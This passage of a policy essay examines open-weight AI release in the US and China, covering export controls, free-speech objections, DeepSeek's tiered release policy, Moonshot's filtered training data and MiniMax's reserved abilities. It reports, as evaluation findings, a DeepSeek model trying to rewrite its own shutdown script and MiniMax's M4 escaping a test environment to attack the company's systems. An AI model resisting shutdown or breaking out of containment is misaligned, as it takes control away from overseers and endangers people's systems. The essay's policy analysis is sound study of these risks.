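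Every option except unrestricted release depends on acting before the weights are published. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes the same point but rejects a simple choice between open and closed release.

A threshold based on dangerous skills would fit the concern better than one based on the computation used in training, but it is harder to apply. Testers can show that a model is able to break into a computer system, but they cannot easily show that no one will teach a model to do so after its release. They would have to fine-tune the model themselves, as an attacker would, and leave some margin in case attackers have better methods.

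Delaying the release of a model's weights works best against cyber risks, because defenders can use the time to repair flaws that the model finds. Delay helps less with models used for translation or planning, because these uses give defenders no comparable flaws to repair.

Vetted access becomes less secure as the number of users grows. If each approved user independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 39% with 50 users and over 99% with 500. Meta released its first LLaMA only to vetted users, and the weights leaked within weeks.

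A Just Security article on software export bans argues that export controls would force developers to check their customers' identities, which would destroy the core of open access. It predicts that such checks would hold back American innovation and do little about foreign risks, and it favors judging models one by one.

Regulators could review each model from a few large developers, but not every modified version of those models. If an American model became as popular as Qwen and each of its 100,000 derivatives needed a licence, an office that reviewed ten every working day would take about 40 years to review them all. A workable system would have to exempt most fine-tuned versions, as the 2025 rule did, and accept that a few might be dangerous.

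### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get permission before they speak. Requiring a licence to publish model weights could be a prior restraint, but the first point of dispute is whether weights are speech.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the rule that he needed a licence to post encryption code online. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, treating source code as speech. That opinion is not binding because the court later withdrew it to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the court made a new decision.

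Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, and no one reads billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. An opposing article in Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" because they are made from expression and produce it. If courts agreed, the government would have to show that a restriction was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. National security is such an interest, but it would be hard to show that a ban was narrow or necessary if the PLA could download an equally good Chinese model.

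*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It still classifies a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to settle the question. The Supreme Court set out a possible pattern in 1965, when it ruled that film censors had to decide quickly and go to court themselves if they wanted to stop a film. Similar rules for weights would prevent an agency from blocking a model by never answering the application. They would also require the agency to give a judge its evidence of harm, some of which might be classified.

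The objection applies only to the government. A developer that delays a release or vets its users voluntarily raises no First Amendment problem.

### When withholding a model would deny the PLA something

Consider two American models. Model A is no stronger than the best Chinese open-weight model. Model B is seven months ahead, roughly Mahmood's estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones. Assume the PLA starts using each model as soon as it can get the weights, and that Chinese developers catch up with B after seven months whatever Washington does.

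| American decision | Time denied to the PLA: Model A | Time denied to the PLA: Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | None | None |
| Publish after three months | None | Three months |
| Publish after a year | None | Seven months |
| Never publish | None | Seven months |

Delaying the release of an American model's weights can keep its capabilities from the PLA only until the weights are released or Chinese developers catch up, whichever comes first. Once they have caught up, withholding the weights still deprives American users of some benefit while keeping almost nothing from the PLA.

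The lead may be shorter for cyber skills, since Zhipu's newest model reportedly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits after about five months.

The assumption that Chinese developers would catch up at the same speed whether or not B is published favours the case for publication. If B were public, they could study its weights and train on top of it. Keeping it on American servers might therefore also slow their next models, although they could still train those models on its answers.

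The table also treats a model's ability as a single quantity. Model A could be level with Chinese models overall but well ahead in one skill that matters to an army, such as finding software flaws, so a regulator would have to compare models skill by skill. The regulator should also include closed Chinese models in the comparison, because the PLA could probably get those from their developers.

Recent American open releases look more like Model A. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026 as an alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were already public, beat Ergo on two coding tests. Withholding Ergo would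 therefore have denied PLA programmers little, unless it proves much cheaper to run than Kimi on their hardware.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was in a similar position by December 2025, when it already trailed many Chinese releases. There is no comparable test of Model B, because the leading American developers sell access to their strongest models without publishing the weights. A rule against publishing those weights would change little unless one of the developers decided to publish them.

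A rule broad enough to cover Ergo would have greater drawbacks. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight AI and proposes legal protection (a safe harbour) for open weights. A second Just Security article, on American technological power, argues that ending American open releases would probably not slow China's progress and would push governments, universities and start-ups towards Chinese models.

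## Limits on release set by Beijing and by Chinese developers

Only Chinese companies and their government can decide whether the public can download the next Qwen, Kimi or DeepSeek model. In 2026 Chinese officials discussed keeping the best models from foreigners, and three developers announced limits of their own. None of these measures is known to restrict China's army or police.

### The talks of summer 2026

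In June and early July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce led meetings with AI companies about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including some not yet released. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) took part, as did the state planning commission. Reuters reported the talks, citing three unnamed people, in a story that The Straits Times republished as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

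Two of the sources said the participants talked about both closed and more open models. One of them said officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law, and limiting who may fund AI start-ups. The limits might cover only future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect. Neither the companies nor the agencies commented.

The talks were part of a wider effort to keep Chinese AI in China. In April the planning commission had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. Officials were also deeply worried that Washington might use Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and exploiting software flaws, against China.

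Chinese legal experts had already outlined a possible system at a roundtable in May. Developers would register basic open-source tools and submit more advanced ones to a security review. The most sensitive models would stay off public sites or be available only inside China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, but the experts' proposal was not a draft law.

A developer cannot publish weights for Chinese users alone, because anyone in China who downloads the files can send them abroad. To keep a model inside the country, the developer would have to run it on its own servers or give the weights only to approved organisations. Ordinary Chinese companies would then lose the free download too, while a ministry or an army institute would probably get approval easily.

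### What Xi said, and what Beijing has decided

On 17 July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers concluded that he had decided in favour of open weights.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees. In the same speech, Xi also called for "security and controllability" and ended by asking for better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" appeared in China's national AI plan of 2017, before anyone had built a large language model, so repeating it was hardly a new decision. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet worked out how to balance them.

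He has no doubt that the government can stop a release. He infers that officials did not see DeepSeek's V4, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. They may also have lacked the time or the tests to judge each model before it came out.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end open release, because the police already watch the platforms where dissidents would need to reach people, and the best models need expensive hardware. Cyber attacks on Chinese interests are more likely to end it. When he wrote in August, American and British government testers had rated recent Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive cyber skills. A month later, Zhipu's newest model reportedly matched Mythos Preview. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, had said in July that China "may make the same calculation as the US" about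 such models (Shen, 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*).

Beijing had announced no general limit on publishing model weights by early December. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma 2026), an article in the party-owned Global Times, quotes a Beijing professor who calls the companies' latest restrictions "self-initiated". That may be true, but a company might also tighten its rules because a regulator spoke to it privately, or to make a law seem unnecessary.

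### How DeepSeek decides whether to publish

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic" risks. It covers four:

- cyber attacks
- chemical and biological weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model

For each risk, DeepSeek's evaluators test what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). A model that can deceive people but rarely does is less worrying than one that often does.

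DeepSeek approves hosted and open release separately. The filters that block dangerous requests and answers on its own servers do not come with the downloaded weights, so the company must test without those filters any model it plans to publish.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to evaluate a version of V4. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the filters and in 12% with them. A military unit running the model on its own network would be using it without the filters unless it added safeguards.

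For each risk, DeepSeek then compares the new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading hosted models, such as those from American companies.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Extra risk analysis, safeguards, tests without filters and committee approval |
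| L3 | At least equal to the leading hosted models | Analysis must show a documented safety margin, and the committee must approve |

A model could be mediocre at biology but as good as the best American model at breaking into computers. It would be L1 for biological risk and L3 for cyber attacks, and DeepSeek would have to meet the L3 condition before publishing it. For L2 models, the company must also consider releasing the weights in stages and must prefer safeguards that still work after users download the weights.

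If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

A model's tier depends on what other companies release. If Moonshot published a model with stronger cyber skills, a DeepSeek model rated L2 could drop to L1 without any change in its capabilities. Successive releases by several developers could raise the limit this way. DeepSeek's method partly accounts for this. Its evaluators must record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

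DeepSeek also judges its own compliance. An ethics committee of at least seven people supervises the policy, with members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts. The teams that test models must be independent of those that release them, but both work for DeepSeek. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

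### Soldiers and police in DeepSeek's rules

Detailed press accounts of the policy mention no rule about military or police users. The four risks are kinds of harm, regardless of who causes them. An army cyber attack would fall under the first risk, and a police propaganda campaign perhaps under the third. But translating intercepted broadcasts or drafting detention papers would not fall under any of the four.

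The policy covers public weights and services that DeepSeek hosts, but not private copies installed for government customers. DeepSeek has reportedly set up systems on the premises of public-sector clients before, so it could withhold an L3 model from the public and still give it to a ministry. There is no public evidence that it has done so or plans to.

DeepSeek used to have an explicit rule. In its model licence of October 2023, DeepSeek (2023) banned use of its models "For military use in any way". V3 came out under that licence in December 2024. Other clauses would have covered many of the police cases:

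| Clause in the 2023 licence | Documented use it might have covered |
|---|---|
| No military use | Army tenders that name DeepSeek |
| No harming people on the basis of predicted personality or behaviour | Fujian prisons' profiles and "control strategies" |
| No harassment or defamation | The covert campaign against critics abroad |
| No fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights | Automated police penalties, if no officer reviewed them |

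Anyone who modified or distilled a DeepSeek model had to pass the restrictions on to later users, a requirement DeepSeek repeated in its answers to licensing questions. The military ban therefore still applied if an integrator fine-tuned the model and sold it under another name.

DeepSeek dropped these restrictions when it switched to the MIT License for R1, just before army units and local governments began asking for its models in large numbers. Legaltech News' *Open Source Licensing* (2025) attributes the older custom licence to R1's weights, probably because DeepSeek had released V3's code under MIT and its weights under the company's own terms. DeepSeek's reason for the change is unknown. A standard licence that lawyers already understand makes a model easier to adopt, which is enough to explain the change without a request from the army.

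Accounts of the new policy also conflict. 程 writes that DeepSeek's licence and acceptable-use terms will cover the four kinds of harm, while ChinaTechNews reports that the company is keeping the MIT License, which contains no such restrictions. DeepSeek could publish separate terms alongside it, but a user who had accepted only the MIT License might not be bound by them.

### Moonshot's filtered training data

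Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before releasing it for download in October 2026. The company said it had removed material about cyber attacks from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous Kimi had scored 33%.

Filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement from one model to the next. Removing much more would probably spoil the model as a coding assistant, because finding flaws in a program takes many of the same skills as writing or repairing one.

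After a developer filters the training data, a user has to teach the model an ability it never learned, whereas a model trained to refuse still has the ability, and anyone who strips the safeguards can use it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, far better than models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

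Hacking skills may be easier to restore than biology skills. K3.1 Pro already has most of them, and a computer can check whether an attack worked, giving the model a clear training signal. A cyber unit could also use its own tools and records for fine-tuning or retrieval. No published experiment shows how much work it would take to bring K3.1 Pro back to 90.5%.

The higher score also suggests that Moonshot trained a version with the material included, at least as an experiment. If the company kept those weights, a state agency could ask for them.

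### MiniMax's reserved abilities

In December MiniMax went further and divided access between the public and a few chosen institutions. Tests had shown that its new M4 model could break published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken. M4 also found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code, and combined several flaws to escape a closed test environment and attack MiniMax's own computers. The company strengthened its defences in response.

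According to Ma, MiniMax said it had restricted some abilities in the public version and would provide them separately to a limited number of "compliant domestic research institutions". This phrase may refer to laboratories that will use M4 to repair Chinese software. Anthropic similarly gave Mythos first to a small group of American organisations.

But a Chinese research institution can be civilian and still work for the army, as many universities do. If one of MiniMax's chosen institutions does classified weapons research, military-civil fusion gives the army a route to abilities that MiniMax withholds from foreigners and ordinary Chinese companies. MiniMax's list of recipients would show how real this concern is.

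Hardware would limit which state users could run M4. The model has 2.74 trillion parameters, according to MiniMax, so at one byte each its weights take up 2,740 GB. Holding them would require five standard servers, each with eight 80 GB chips. A county police bureau is unlikely to buy that many, but a military laboratory could, and it would not need American chips because MiniMax designed the model to run well on Huawei's.

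### Who would still have access

The Chinese measures would affect the state and everyone else differently:

| Measure | Foreign users | Chinese public | Army and police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic use only (proposed) | No access | Access if approved | Access by contract or order |
| DeepSeek withholds an L3 model's weights | Hosted access at most | Hosted access at most | Possibly a private copy |
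| Moonshot filters training data | Weaker hacking skills | Weaker hacking skills | The same, unless they retrain it or get an unfiltered version |
| MiniMax reserves some abilities | Public version | Public version | Possibly the full version, through a chosen institution |

Only Moonshot's measure weakens the copy that the army downloads. The other measures control who receives a model, and Chinese law gives the state several ways to obtain a model from a reluctant company.

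Foreign governments that want China to stop publishing its strongest models should consider that this would shift the balance between states in China's favour. If Beijing kept those models for domestic use, foreign companies would lose a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, and foreign armies could no longer study the models the PLA uses, while the PLA would lose little. The public would be safer from criminals, which could justify the loss for a very dangerous model.

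### Use restrictions on the state

DeepSeek could restore its ban on military use. Its 2023 licence sent disputes to the courts of its home city, so the company would not have to enforce a foreign judgment in China, as Meta would. But the Chinese Communist Party controls both those courts and the army.

A ban might work better against integrators, because they are companies with reputations and other customers to protect, and a developer could complain about one without accusing the PLA of anything. The government could also make the ban binding by telling army buyers to reject any system whose model licence forbids military use, but it has little reason to, since it wants civilian technology to reach the army.

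Outsiders could catch some breaches by searching tenders and award notices for model names, but they could not confirm compliance, because units that took the ban more seriously would have more reason to leave the model's name out.

### Agreements between governments

A government can also promise to limit what its own forces do with AI. China made its clearest commitment of this kind in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement restricts a use rather than a model, which is sensible because the same weights can help a hospital write records and a military headquarters plan a strike. The two leaders did not set up inspections.

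Beijing has given less support to broader agreements. China endorsed a general call for responsible military AI at a summit in The Hague in 2023 but declined to sign a more detailed document in Seoul the next year. At a third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a set of principles, but China and the United States did not.

Newer talks are broader. China and the United States have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Ma describes both without mentioning any limits on armies. John Quelch, the American president of Duke Kunshan University, told Global Times that China and the United States could usefully cooperate on model testing, technical standards and ways to notify each other of serious incidents.

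Military promises about AI are hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but a model is a set of files that fits on a disk, and no inspector can prove that an army has no hidden copy. If the army allowed it, inspectors could check a particular machine by computing a hash, a short code derived from the model's files, and comparing it with the hash of a version that both sides had tested. Changing a single weight would change the hash. The check would confirm which model was on that machine that day, but not what the army ran elsewhere.

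A promise about nuclear decisions may be slightly easier to check, because it concerns only a few command systems and their operators. Governments could exchange descriptions of their procedures or watch each other's exercises. Each government would have to reveal things it normally keeps secret, and could still change the software after the visitors left.

### Shared testing

Testing is easier to arrange because some of it needs no permission. American and British government laboratories tested Kimi K3's cyber capabilities after Moonshot released it. Foreign testers could check DeepSeek's grading the same way. If DeepSeek published a model as L1, testers could run it without filters alongside other open-weight models and see whether it was weaker in all four areas.

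Chinese and foreign laboratories could also agree on the tests before a release, so that neither side could dismiss the results as biased. They would have to keep the most dangerous test questions secret, because those questions might teach someone how to attack a power grid. To allow testing of an unpublished model, a Chinese developer would have to let foreigners use it on the developer's own servers, and Beijing might treat that as an export of sensitive technology.

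Shared tests would show what a model can do, including whether it gives reckless military advice, which the PLA has its own reasons to want to know. But they would not identify the model's users, and they would miss the abilities MiniMax reserves for chosen institutions unless the company let foreign testers examine the version those institutions receive.
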